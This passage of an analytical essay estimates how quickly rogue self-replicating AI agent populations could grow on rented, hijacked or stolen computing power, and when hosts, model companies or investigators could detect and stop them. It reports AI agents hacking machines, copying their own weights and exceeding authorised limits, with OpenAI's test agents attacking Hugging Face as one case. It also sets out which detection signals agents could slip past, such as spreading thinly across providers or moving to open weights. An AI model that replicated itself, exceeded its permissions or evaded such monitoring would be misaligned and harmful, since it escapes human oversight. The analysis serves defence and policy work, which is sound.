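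Savings can shorten the recovery further. A population that loses 900 of its 1,000 instances but keeps their $604,800 in savings can start 900 new ones as soon as it finds hosts that will accept them. A takedown therefore does much more damage if someone freezes the money on the same day, as happened to some of the cryptocurrency in the June 2026 operation.

### Who can shut down what

Each company or authority can act on only part of a population.

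| Who acts | What they can stop | Usual basis for acting | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Instances on its machines | Contract with the customer | Does not control other hosts |
| Model company | API-dependent instances that use its model | Contract with the customer | Can't stop downloaded weights |
| Weight repository | New downloads from its site | Terms of use | Instances can copy weights from each other |
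| Domain registrar | A web address that agents use | Contract or court order | Many agents need no address |
| Police | Servers, domains and money | Criminal law and court orders | Borders, and the need to suspect a crime |

Hosting companies have the most direct control. They can usually close an account for breaking their terms without proving a crime. Closing a paying account loses them revenue, but during a chip shortage they can rent the machine to someone else almost immediately. The shortage of 2026 may therefore make them more willing to act on weak evidence against small customers.

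Hosts are not always legally required to act against an agent. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires them to let people report illegal content, and a host that knows about such content and does nothing can become liable for it. An agent that writes product descriptions for paying clients might not be illegal content, even if nobody authorised it to run.

A model company can refuse service in every country at once to agents that depend on its API, but it can't do this to agents that carry their own weights. Removing a model from Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models, would also achieve little once a population exists. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that in most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the machine it was already on. In a smaller number, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded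 them from Hugging Face without any suggestion to do so, but it could still have used the local copy if the site had been unavailable. Removal would mainly affect lawful users and populations that have not yet started.

Registrars can suspend a domain more easily when criminals registered it themselves than when it belongs to an innocent company whose website was hacked. Nosyk and colleagues note that suspending the company's domain would also cut off its own visitors, so the host or the website's owner has to remove the malicious part. The same problem arises if an agent runs on hijacked machines, because seizing the whole server would stop the owner's business as well as the agent.

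Police can compel uncooperative companies only within their own country. Elsewhere they need help from local authorities, which takes time to arrange. Nine countries took part in the November operation against StealC. Police also need evidence of a crime. If agents pay their bills and do lawful work, the host's ordinary right to end a contract may be more useful than a court order.

### Could automated defence match copying within the hour?

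Palisade argues that new copies appear faster than people can find and remove them. In the simulation with unlimited targets, the population doubles every 53 minutes, so to stop growth, defenders would have to shut instances down after an average of less than 76 minutes. This limit rises as copying succeeds less often, to about 2 hours 40 minutes at a success rate of 33%, about 4 hours 20 minutes at 19%, and nearly 13 hours at 6%. An average response time of six hours, which only 16% of hosts achieved in 2018, would stop growth at the 6% rate but not at the higher ones.

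But a population that rents its machines can grow only as fast as it earns the money to rent more. If an instance loses its reserve when it is shut down, hosts can stop even the higher-earning population by responding in less than a week on average. Responding within an hour matters mainly against agents that can get machines without paying for them.

Automatic shutdowns are possible when the evidence is clear. Three of the registrars that Nosyk and colleagues notified had median response times of a few minutes. But anyone can visit a fake bank website and see it, whereas an agent works inside a machine that the host may not be allowed to inspect.

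A host could still look for outward signs. Palisade lists large file transfers, unusual patterns of GPU use, newly started model servers and scans of other computers. The first three are routine among customers who rent GPUs to run language models. Scanning is more suspicious, but an agent that rents its machines doesn't need to do it.

False alarms are also a serious problem when offenders are rare. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers, 100 of whom are rogue agents, and its detector flags 99% of the agents and 1% of the legitimate customers. It would flag 99 agents and 999 legitimate customers. If the company closed all these accounts automatically, about ten out of eleven closures would be mistakes. If people reviewed each case first, the response would take longer than an hour.

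Attackers have already automated steps that used to give people time to respond. Criminals who specialise in breaking into networks often pass their access to another group. Kutscher reports that the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and advises companies to treat even minor malware alerts as urgent. A company protecting its own network can do this more easily than a hosting provider, which can't treat every new model server as an attack.

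A temporary suspension would reduce the harm from false alarms. The host could automatically disconnect a suspicious machine from the internet, keep its data and ask the customer to respond. A legitimate customer might lose a few hours of work. An agent could not earn money or copy itself while disconnected, although it might answer the host's questions convincingly. Hosts could reserve this measure for new accounts without a verified identity, where a mistake would affect fewer established businesses.

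## Does stolen computing power remove the limits?

An agent that runs on hijacked computers doesn't pay rent or open accounts, so it doesn't need to earn money or pass identity checks. A population of such agents grows as fast as they can find and take over suitable machines. But most computers on the internet can't run a capable language model, and those that can are often expensive enough that their owners monitor them.

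For agents that steal their hardware, the addition rate is

machines each instance tries per day × share of them that can run the model × success rate on those machines

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, but every target they attacked could run the model. If each instance instead tried 20 machines a day, one in 100 had a suitable GPU, and the agent succeeded on a third of those, the population would grow by 6.7% a day and double in about ten days. If owners removed intruders after 20 days on average, the population would also lose 5% a day, and the doubling time would rise to about 42 days.

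The number of suitable machines is the carrying capacity in the logistic equation. As the population takes them over, each instance finds fewer free ones. In this example, additions fall to 5% a day once the population holds a quarter of the suitable machines, so growth stops there. If 10,000 machines were suitable, the population would level off at 2,500.

### A worm that reasons on hijacked GPUs

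Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested this kind of growth on an isolated virtual network. Their June 2026 preprint, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, was led from the University of Toronto and describes the AI-driven worm mentioned near the start.

The network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected appliances and equipment (IoT devices). The researchers gave them security flaws common in company networks. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. When it took over a machine with a GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. Worm copies on weaker machines also used that model for their reasoning.

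The worm ran 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations.

Counting the machine it started on, the worm grew from one copy to 21.4 in a week, which is 4.4 doublings, or roughly one every 38 hours. Growth was probably faster at first, when more machines were uninfected. If the worm could eventually have taken all 33 machines and its growth followed a logistic curve, its early doubling time was about 29 hours. If it could never have taken some of them, the early doubling time was even shorter.

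The number of independent instances grew less than the number of copies, because a copy on a printer stops working if it loses contact with every GPU that runs the model.

Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the computing power. This is true of money, so the attacker doesn't have to save up before spreading, which slows agents on rented hardware. But failed attacks still use time on the hijacked GPUs and give defenders a chance to detect the attacker.

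Fixing a single flaw also protects far fewer machines from the Toronto worm than from an ordinary worm. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, relied on a fixed set of flaws, so installing the right update protected a machine. The Toronto worm works out an attack for each target. During the run, it read published security advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended.

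The researchers gave the worm an important advantage by planting the flaws in the network. However, they left out features that would have helped it hide, because their question did not require them. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can keep such a worm going for a week, but the share of machines it reached is a poor guide to the share it would reach on the internet.

### Stealing access to other people's models

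Agents can also steal inference without taking over a GPU. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described a campaign in which people had directed an agent to do this. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec ran a honeypot over the summer, a decoy that looked like a poorly protected AI system. An agent that Symantec calls Skynet attacked it and revealed its full instructions.

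The instructions came with more than 70 tools and let the agent take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. It searched for exposed AI systems and access keys, stole data, and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. The victims paid for the tokens and the computing power. Symantec thought the operation was designed to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next".

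Whether a population of agents can grow on stolen computing power depends on how long the stolen access lasts. An agent that uses a leading model costs about $72 a day, so a stolen key with $1,000 left to spend would support it for two weeks. If each agent found one such key a week and used it to start another agent, the population would gain 14% a day from new agents and lose 7% as keys ran out, so it would double in about ten days. If each found one key every two weeks, new agents would only replace those lost. Owners who set low spending limits or notice an unusual bill reduce how long each key lasts, so the agents have to find more of them.

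Symantec's evidence doesn't show which of these cases applies. The honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but TechRadar notes that Symantec gives neither the number of attackers nor the number of victims. Many of the requests may have had nothing to do with Skynet. Skynet is also not strictly a rogue agent while its operators control it. The case does show that criminals have begun to build agents that run on other people's accounts, and that such an agent can reveal its instructions to whoever runs the model it tries to use.

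### A model spread over fifteen television boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic's red team describe experiments with cheap household devices, which are numerous and often badly protected. They conclude that small models may be months away from copying themselves across such devices, with a doubling time of days.

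One experiment tested whether the hardware could run a useful model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the researchers split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second.

At that speed, an agent needs about 26 minutes to write the 600 tokens of a single step in the earlier cost example. One of Pan and colleagues' agents took 32 steps to copy itself. Writing that many steps would take nearly 14 hours, and reading the results of each step would add more time.

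Setting up a model on a new device takes longer. Anthropic estimates 71 to 150 hours for the Gemma model at the speed of the TV boxes, and 28 to 51 hours for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. If Gemma spent all of that time producing tokens, it would produce 100,000 to 210,000. An agent with an A100 to itself would produce that many in 50 minutes to 1 hour 45 minutes, at the 34 tokens per second estimated earlier. The setup is slow because of the boxes' hardware, and the task is about the same size as in Palisade's tests.

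The doubling time depends on whether the agent can reuse its work. A new instance needs 15 boxes. If the agent works out the setup once and repeats it on the other 14 with an ordinary script, the population could double in roughly three to six days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's "doubling time of days". If it had to work out the setup separately for each box, one new instance would take between six weeks and three months. The time would be closer to the faster figure if the boxes were identical and to the slower one if they were a mixture of ovens, cameras and televisions.

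In another experiment, the researchers tested whether models could copy themselves across eight virtual Android devices on Google's cloud, where they had deliberately left a way in. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that no other open-weight model completed the test.

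But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so it could not run on the devices it was taking over. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Tom's Hardware rightly points out that this does not show a small model copying itself. The population probably never grew beyond one by Crawley and Tanaka's way of counting, because the installed models could not have continued the spread.

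The small models did better at individual steps. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, from small Nvidia boards to Apple computers and server chips. Zhou and Freeman find that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them.

They project that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if past rates of improvement continue. The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a measure of general ability. General ability is a reasonable guide to whether a model can finish a long technical task, but a model could match GLM-5.2's score and still fail to copy itself. Better models would also not make the boxes faster, although they might need fewer tokens for the same work.

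### How fast did earlier worms spread?

Ordinary worms have spread much faster than any of these agents could. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database servers in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, while the weights of a 26-billion-parameter model, at half a byte per parameter, are about 32 million times as large. For Code Red, Moore and colleagues give a doubling time of about 37 minutes, compared with 23 minutes from the curve Staniford and colleagues fitted.

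Mirai, which spread through cameras, routers and other household devices in 2016, is a closer comparison for the TV boxes. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis and colleagues, 2017) reports an initial doubling time of about 76 minutes and nearly 65,000 infected devices in the first 20 hours. Mirai got in by trying a short list of factory passwords, and it peaked at about 600,000 devices because only so many still had those passwords. If it had kept doubling at its initial rate, it would have passed a billion devices before the end of the second day.

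| Program | Early doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | Real outbreak |
| Code Red (July 2001) | 37 minutes | Real outbreak |
| Opus 4.6 in Palisade's simulator | 53 minutes | Extrapolation with unlimited easy targets |
| Mirai (2016) | 76 minutes | Real outbreak |
| Toronto worm | 29 to 38 hours | Calculated from totals on a test network |
| Gemma model on TV boxes | 3 to 6 days | Calculated from measured speed, if the setup is reusable |

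All three real outbreaks slowed within hours or days because the worms ran short of vulnerable machines or of network capacity to reach them. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat in Anthropic's study less novel than it seems. That is fair for spreading through badly protected devices, which Mirai did ten years ago without any AI. But an agent can also adapt to devices its makers never planned for, which is new. This raises the number of devices it could take over but slows its spread.

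A slow worm also gives people time to clean up. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that Anthropic's researchers cite the example of Mirai, where internet providers that quarantined infected homes removed 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% when they did not notify customers. At a constant rate, these figures correspond to losses of about 18% and 10% a day. Before counting losses, a population would have to double in less than 3.8 days to outgrow the quarantine, or in less than 7.2 days to outgrow the slower clean-up. Mirai spread fast enough to outgrow both, but a model on TV boxes would be close to the limit.

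Splitting a model across boxes makes the problem worse, because all 15 have to work. If each box has a 10% chance of dropping out per day, an instance loses one about every 16 hours. It would need replacements much faster than it could set them up from scratch.

A quieter program may lose devices more slowly than these rates suggest. Mirai drew attention by flooding websites with traffic, and restarting a device removed the program. Software that stored its files permanently and attacked nobody might stay on a television for years. But Tom's Hardware expects a split model's traffic to be very easy to detect, because its parts exchange data constantly and each new group of devices has to receive multi-gigabyte files.

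### How many machines are there to steal?

Servers that already run open-weight models are an obvious source of stolen computing power. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting such models. They counted over roughly ten months, so fewer were online at any one time. Many could run only small models.

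Suppose half of these machines are online at once, a tenth of those have enough memory for the 27-billion-parameter model, and an agent could take over a third of that tenth. That leaves about 2,900 machines, fewer than the 4,900 chips in the earlier estimate of short-term rentals. These shares are guesses, so the result could be ten times too high or too low.

Home computers with gaming cards are another source. Microsoft counted about 394,000 Windows computers infected with the password-stealing program Lumma over two months in 2025. If one in 100 had a card that could run the same model in compressed form, a population of agents that infected as many computers would have gained about 3,900 usable machines. But people turn home computers off and are likely to notice when a game runs badly.

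If a population started with one instance, lost none and could occupy at most 2,900 machines, doubling every 53 minutes would take it to half of those machines in ten hours and 90% in 13. With the Toronto worm's doubling time of 29 hours, it would take about two weeks to reach half and another four days to reach 90%. A faster worm would reach the same ceiling sooner, but that ceiling is still fewer instances than a single large data centre can run.

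Cryptojacking shows that criminals can control far more machines than this for long periods, but most of those machines are the wrong kind. The Skynet agent installed XMRig, a program used mainly to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency whose mining method favours ordinary processors over GPUs. In early 2018 the security company Proofpoint estimated that Smominru, a botnet of more than 526,000 Windows computers, was mining about $8,500 worth of Monero a day, or 1.6 cents per machine. The whole botnet's proceeds would have rented about 177 GPUs at $48 a day each.

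Household devices are even more numerous and weaker. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million Android devices at its peak. Anthropic calculates that a botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 instances of the Gemma model, with 15 devices for each instance. But Tom's Hardware reports that their combined output would equal that of only about 40 H100s. At Nebius' on-demand price, 40 H100s cost $4,320 a day, so the computing power of each stolen device would be worth about a fifth of a cent per day.

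The number of instances can therefore be misleading when the hardware differs so much. The 133,000 slow instances could do about as much thinking as a few hundred agents on rented servers. They would be hard to remove from two million homes, but they would find new victims slowly and could hardly keep up with defenders using faster models.

The figures are based on the assumption that every infected device helps to run a model. Tom's Hardware mentions a hybrid that handles routine work with conventional code and uses a model only when something unexpected happens. A hybrid would spread much faster than a population of complete instances, since most devices would carry only a small program. Like the Toronto worm, it would have many infected machines and far fewer that can run a model.

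If agents could take over data-centre GPUs in large numbers, they would no longer be short of computing power. Anthropic warned in a study that future agents might target such chips, but its experiments did not show agents doing so, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). The chip shortage of 2026 probably helps defenders, because when customers have booked nearly every chip, an intruder has to displace somebody's work. A customer who pays $43 an hour for a server with eight H200s is likely to complain if it slows down.

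### Amodei's forecast of an internet-wide botnet

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much stronger claim in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which considers a more capable swarm behaving like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he warned that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a botnet that defenders could not easily remove. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

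Several researchers disagreed in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said it was completely unrealistic for now to think such models could appear all over the world, because the most capable ones need massive data centres and very little of the world's computing infrastructure can host them. He said the fears would seem more realistic with evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems.

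Palisade and the Toronto group have now both produced that evidence for small models on test networks. Thickstun's point about hardware holds up better, though it is somewhat overstated, since a trillion-parameter open-weight model fits on one server with eight chips. But an intruder could reach and keep few such servers, and the estimates above suggest thousands of usable smaller machines, perhaps tens of thousands, far short of the entire internet.

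Vishal Misra of Columbia University and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne objected to Amodei's example. Misra said the security of the test environments was extremely lax and that the agents communicated because their training had rewarded it. Guerrero-Saade, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, called the hack a case of negligence. Their objections are good reasons not to read the incident as a sign of rebellion, but they are less reassuring about growth, because much of the internet is negligently protected too. Gulf News notes that schools, hospitals and water companies can take years to update their software.

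Even a population that doubled every six days would double 30 times in six months, enough to turn one instance into a billion if nothing stopped it. Amodei's forecast therefore depends less on time than on how many machines the agents could take over and how quickly owners would recover them. Mirai and Kimwolf, two of the largest botnets of household devices, each controlled a tiny fraction of the billions of devices online. An agent that can find a different weakness in each kind of device could take over more, but nobody has measured how many more.

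However, a botnet doesn't need a language model on every device. A few hundred capable agents could write ordinary malware and use it to control millions of machines, much as human criminals do. Thickstun's objection about hosting would then hardly apply. This is the more plausible version of Amodei's scenario. The number of agents would grow little, so their doubling time would be a poor guide to the damage. If the agents still ran on their developer's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, defenders would have a way to stop them, but malware already released would stay on the infected devices.

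## When would a growing population become visible?

Hosting companies, banks and police can act against a rogue population only if they know about it. A host may close a suspicious account without learning that the same agents rent machines from twenty other companies. A population becomes visible when someone able to act against it recognises that seemingly unconnected incidents come from one growing population.

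First the population has to grow large enough to leave signs that someone could recognise, and then someone has to work out what the signs mean. For a population that grows exponentially,

time to visibility = doubling time × log2(threshold / starting number) + recognition time

The threshold is the population size at which recognisable signs appear. The number of doublings needed to reach it is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the starting population. The table uses an example threshold of 10,000 instances, which takes 13.3 doublings to reach from one instance and 3.3 from 1,000. The last column shows how much the population would grow if recognition took another ten days after the threshold was reached.

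| Doubling time | From 1 to 10,000 | From 1,000 to 10,000 | Growth during ten more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 hours | 3.3 hours | until machines run out |
| 1 day | 13 days | 3.3 days | 1,024-fold |
| 10 days | 4.4 months | 33 days | twofold |
| 39 days | 17 months | 4.3 months | 19% |
| 88 days | 3.2 years | 9.6 months | 8% |

A doubling time of one hour is close to the one in Palisade's simulation with unlimited targets, and one day is slightly shorter than the Toronto worm's doubling time. The last two rows are for the population in which each instance earns $60 a day, first with no losses and then with 1% of instances lost per day.

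Earlier detection helps most against populations that grow slowly. If investigators could detect a population at 1,000 instances instead of 10,000, they would gain more than four months if it doubled every 39 days, but only 3.3 days if it doubled daily. Against a population that doubles daily, they would do better to shorten the ten days they take to recognise what they have detected, because it could grow a thousandfold in that time if it found enough machines.

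A population can also level off before it reaches the threshold. The earlier rough estimate was that agents could take over 2,900 exposed model servers. A population limited to those would never reach 10,000, however fast it doubled, so investigators who relied on its size would miss it.

The starting number matters because rogue agents may not begin as a single instance. If a group as large as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on a mathematical problem escaped together, it would already be large enough to notice, and the only delay would be the time people took to recognize it.

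Cooperating agents might also skip the long quiet phase. In the earlier example, where the critical size is 463, a population must start above that size to grow, so it needs at most 4.4 doublings to reach 10,000, though the first would be slow. Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers estimate the critical size by testing gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments. Investigators could also use this estimate to work out how small a population they need to be able to recognise.

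### Would the agents show up in the world's computing power?

Running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power, so tracking how many AI chips are in use might reveal them. The best public figures come from *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from the research institute Epoch AI. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

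By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some were still waiting to be installed, so about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The figure of roughly 20 million for late 2025 in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) counts individual chips of all types, not H100-equivalents.

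The stock of AI chips has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If sales kept growing at that rate through the third quarter of 2026, about 40 million H100-equivalents would be in operation at the end of that year.

The table compares these totals with 10,000 instances, which need 10,000 H100s if each has its own chip and 2,500 if four instances share a chip. The Nebius figure is the earlier estimate based on its revenue, and the small provider is hypothetical.

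| Compared with | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Share, one chip per instance | Share, four instances per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2026 (extrapolated) | 40 million | 0.025% | 0.006% |
| World, end of 2025 | 16 million | 0.06% | 0.016% |
| OpenAI's use, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 0.6% | 0.14% |
| xAI's Colossus 1 data centre | 300,000 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Nebius (rough estimate) | 88,000 | 11% | 2.8% |
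| Small provider | 5,000 | 200% | 50% |

The world figures are far too imprecise to reveal a population of this size. The two assumptions about installation time differ by 4 million H100-equivalents, 400 times what the agents would use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the source of the OpenAI figure, gives a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Even if all 10,000 instances ran on OpenAI's chips, their use would equal only about 1% of the width of that range.

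A more precise count of chips wouldn't help much either, because an agent that rents a chip doesn't change the number of chips in the world. Detecting the agents would require knowing what each chip is doing, and for most chips there is no public breakdown. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest, more than 8 million H100-equivalents, served other language models, recommendation systems, image generators, scientific research and other uses.

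Even large physical movements of chips are hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is 66 times what the 10,000 instances would need at one chip each. One clue, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, was that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI published that analysis in September 2026, more than eight months after the period it covers.

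Electricity use has the same weakness. A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, so ten thousand chips would need around 20 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that much new demand at a single site, but not if it were spread over dozens of data centres that were already running. Chip rents are also a poor warning sign. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the roughly 30% rise in rents in early 2026, and an increase caused by rogue agents would look the same.

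A population with one H100 per instance would need 400,000 instances to reach even 1% of the world's estimated computing capacity at the end of 2026. A population of 10,000 that doubled every 39 days would take about seven months to reach that size, if it could find enough chips, and the world's capacity would have grown in the meantime. Other signs would therefore almost certainly reveal a population before total computing use did.

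A single provider has a much better chance of noticing the population. The hypothetical small provider could not fit 10,000 instances with one chip each, and at four instances per chip they would fill half of its machines. Its staff would notice so many new customers, although during a chip shortage they might see them only as welcome business. But the population could instead spread evenly over the 34 providers in the earlier estimate of short-term supply. At four instances per chip, 10,000 instances would then occupy about 74 chips at each provider.

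### Which signs could appear earlier?

Agents' actions reveal them sooner than their use of computing power does. Different people see each kind of sign, and each kind also has an ordinary explanation.

| Sign | Who sees it | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse reports | Hosting companies and blocklist operators | Human spammers and hackers |
| Fraud complaints | Banks, marketplaces and police | Human fraudsters |
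| Payment patterns | Banks, exchanges, stablecoin issuers, and anyone who reads a public blockchain | A company that pays many contractors or funds its customers' wallets |
| Weight downloads | Hugging Face and other repositories | Developers who install a popular model |
| Network traffic | Hosts, internet providers and the owners of attacked machines | Backups and ordinary model servers |
| API logs | The company that runs the model | Authorised agents |

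Counting abuse reports is a poor way to detect a small population. Suppose a hosting company receives an average of 100 complaints a day, and the number varies by about ten from day to day. Another 30 a day would stand out. If each rogue instance causes one complaint every 100 days and a tenth of the population uses this host, the population must reach 30,000 before it causes 30 extra complaints a day there.

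If ten such hosts pooled their figures, their combined total would be 1,000 complaints a day, with a variation of about 32. An increase of 95 would stand out, and 9,500 instances would cause it. The hosts would therefore detect the population 1.7 doublings earlier than without pooling, or 65 days earlier if it doubles every 39 days.

The hosts could do far better by looking for complaints that have something in common. A population of ten instances would already cause three matching complaints in a month. If that were enough to start an investigation, the hosts would detect the 39-day population more than a year earlier than by counting complaints. But if the complaints describe nothing more specific than spam, nobody can tell these three from the other 30,000 that the ten hosts receive that month.

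Copies sometimes carry something that could link them. In the chain of four virtual machines described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each agent forwarded the original prompt to the next copy. An investigator with the disks from two of these machines could have found the same instructions on both. The weights would be less useful as evidence, because every lawful user of the model has the same file. However, three companies rented out the four machines, so no single company could have seen the whole chain.

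Fraud complaints take longer to arrive, since victims may not notice a loss for weeks. The agents' fraud might also be a small share of the total. If 10,000 instances each made $60 a day from fraud, they would take $600,000 a day, about 1.3% of the average daily losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. American banks have 30 days to report a suspicious transaction to the authorities, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. In 60 days, a population that doubles every ten days would grow 64-fold.

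Payments can be a very sensitive sign of a growing population or a nearly useless one, depending on the payment system. Ling and colleagues found at most $20.3 million of independent trade on x402 in 280 days, or about $72,500 a day. If 150 instances each paid $48 a day in rent through x402, they would increase that trade by a tenth, and anyone could see the increase on the public blockchain. The same payments would go unnoticed among ordinary bank payments or large cryptocurrency transfers. Even after noticing the payments, someone would have to find out what they were for.

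A slowly growing population would be hard to detect from weight downloads. At 10,000 instances, the population that doubles every 39 days adds about 180 a day. If each new instance downloaded its weights, that would make roughly 5,400 downloads a month, while a popular model can have millions. The actual number could be lower, since most of Palisade's successful agents did not download anything.

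When agents break into machines to copy themselves, network traffic can reveal them before the new copy works, because they search for targets and then transfer many gigabytes. AISI's security team discovered its agents' unauthorised actions in July 2026 through unusual data transfers. But AISI was monitoring its own systems, whereas a company that rents out GPUs for running language models expects its customers to download large files.

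API logs give the most complete view of agents that depend on a company's model. The company receives every request from every instance, including the instructions and the results of earlier steps, so it could in principle recognise a population of a few dozen agents. But it would need a reason to look, and rapid growth alone is not suspicious because authorised use also grows fast. According to Epoch AI, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers has recently doubled about once a month, which is faster than a rogue population that doubled every 39 days.

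The logs are also useful only while the agents send requests to the company. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. In that time, a population that doubles every 39 days would grow from one instance to about 35. Long before it reached 10,000, it could switch to downloaded weights of similar ability, at least for breaking into computers, and the company would have no more requests to log.

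National surveys are much less sensitive. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase. This is mild evidence against a very large wave of attacks on the public, but it can't rule out a population of thousands. One percentage point of American adults is about 2.7 million people, so 10,000 instances would each have to affect about 270 adults to raise the survey result by one point. Even then, sampling error could hide the change.

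### Who could put the signs together?

Nobody appears to combine all six kinds of sign. Some organisations combine one kind across many companies. Blocklist operators such as abuse.ch collect reports of malicious servers, the FBI collects complaints from victims of internet crime, and blockchain analysts group wallets that share a source of funds. A model company can compare all the accounts that use its model. But an analyst who links a group of wallets usually can't see which servers the money paid for, and the host renting out those servers can't see where else the customer rents.

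Suppose a population has instances at 20 hosts, and each host closes one suspicious account and regards the case as solved. None of them would have detected the population. If they combined the evidence they already had, they might find that the accounts had paid from related wallets and run the same prompt, which would make the population visible.

Companies could compare some evidence without sharing customers' files. A program can turn a prompt into a short code, called a hash, and two companies that find the same hash know they have the same text. Hashing takes little computing power and protects privacy fairly well, but it misses near matches, because changing one character of the prompt produces an entirely different hash. Comparing the text itself would find near matches, but it would mean sharing what may be a legitimate customer's work.

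Combining more signs would also produce more false alarms. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK reports that the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence was behind them. Mullin also said he was 98% certain that the incidents were unrelated to each other and were not cyberattacks.

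The investigations pointed to ordinary faults. The aviation agency's problem came from installing a router, JPMorgan's from a software bug and Microsoft's from a lack of network capacity. Several failures in one month had looked like a pattern to people who already expected one. Investigators searching for rogue agents could make the same mistake, and each false alarm takes time away from real cases.

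### How long did discovery take in 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has the clearest timeline. Accounts give different dates for its discovery because they refer to different steps in that process. The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's conclusion about its agents are from OpenAI's technical report, and the other dates are from IBTimes UK.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack began |
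|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected unusual activity | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its investigation | 46 |

The first public sign came five days after the attack began, and the explanation came four days later. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but not what was happening inside OpenAI's test environment. Although the agents were on its own infrastructure, OpenAI did not notice the unusual activity until three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

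This was a fairly easy case. The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one, and some of them had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face is a technology company with the skills to investigate, and OpenAI could search its own records once it suspected a connection. Investigators would have neither advantage against a population on rented machines around the world, since no single company would have records of all its agents. But OpenAI had not expected such an attack, and companies may recognise the next one sooner.

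It took much longer to discover that an AI agent had accessed a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The access took place in June 2026 and came to light in August, about one to three months later. Accessing a portal probably leaves fewer signs for the victim to notice than attacking dozens of servers.

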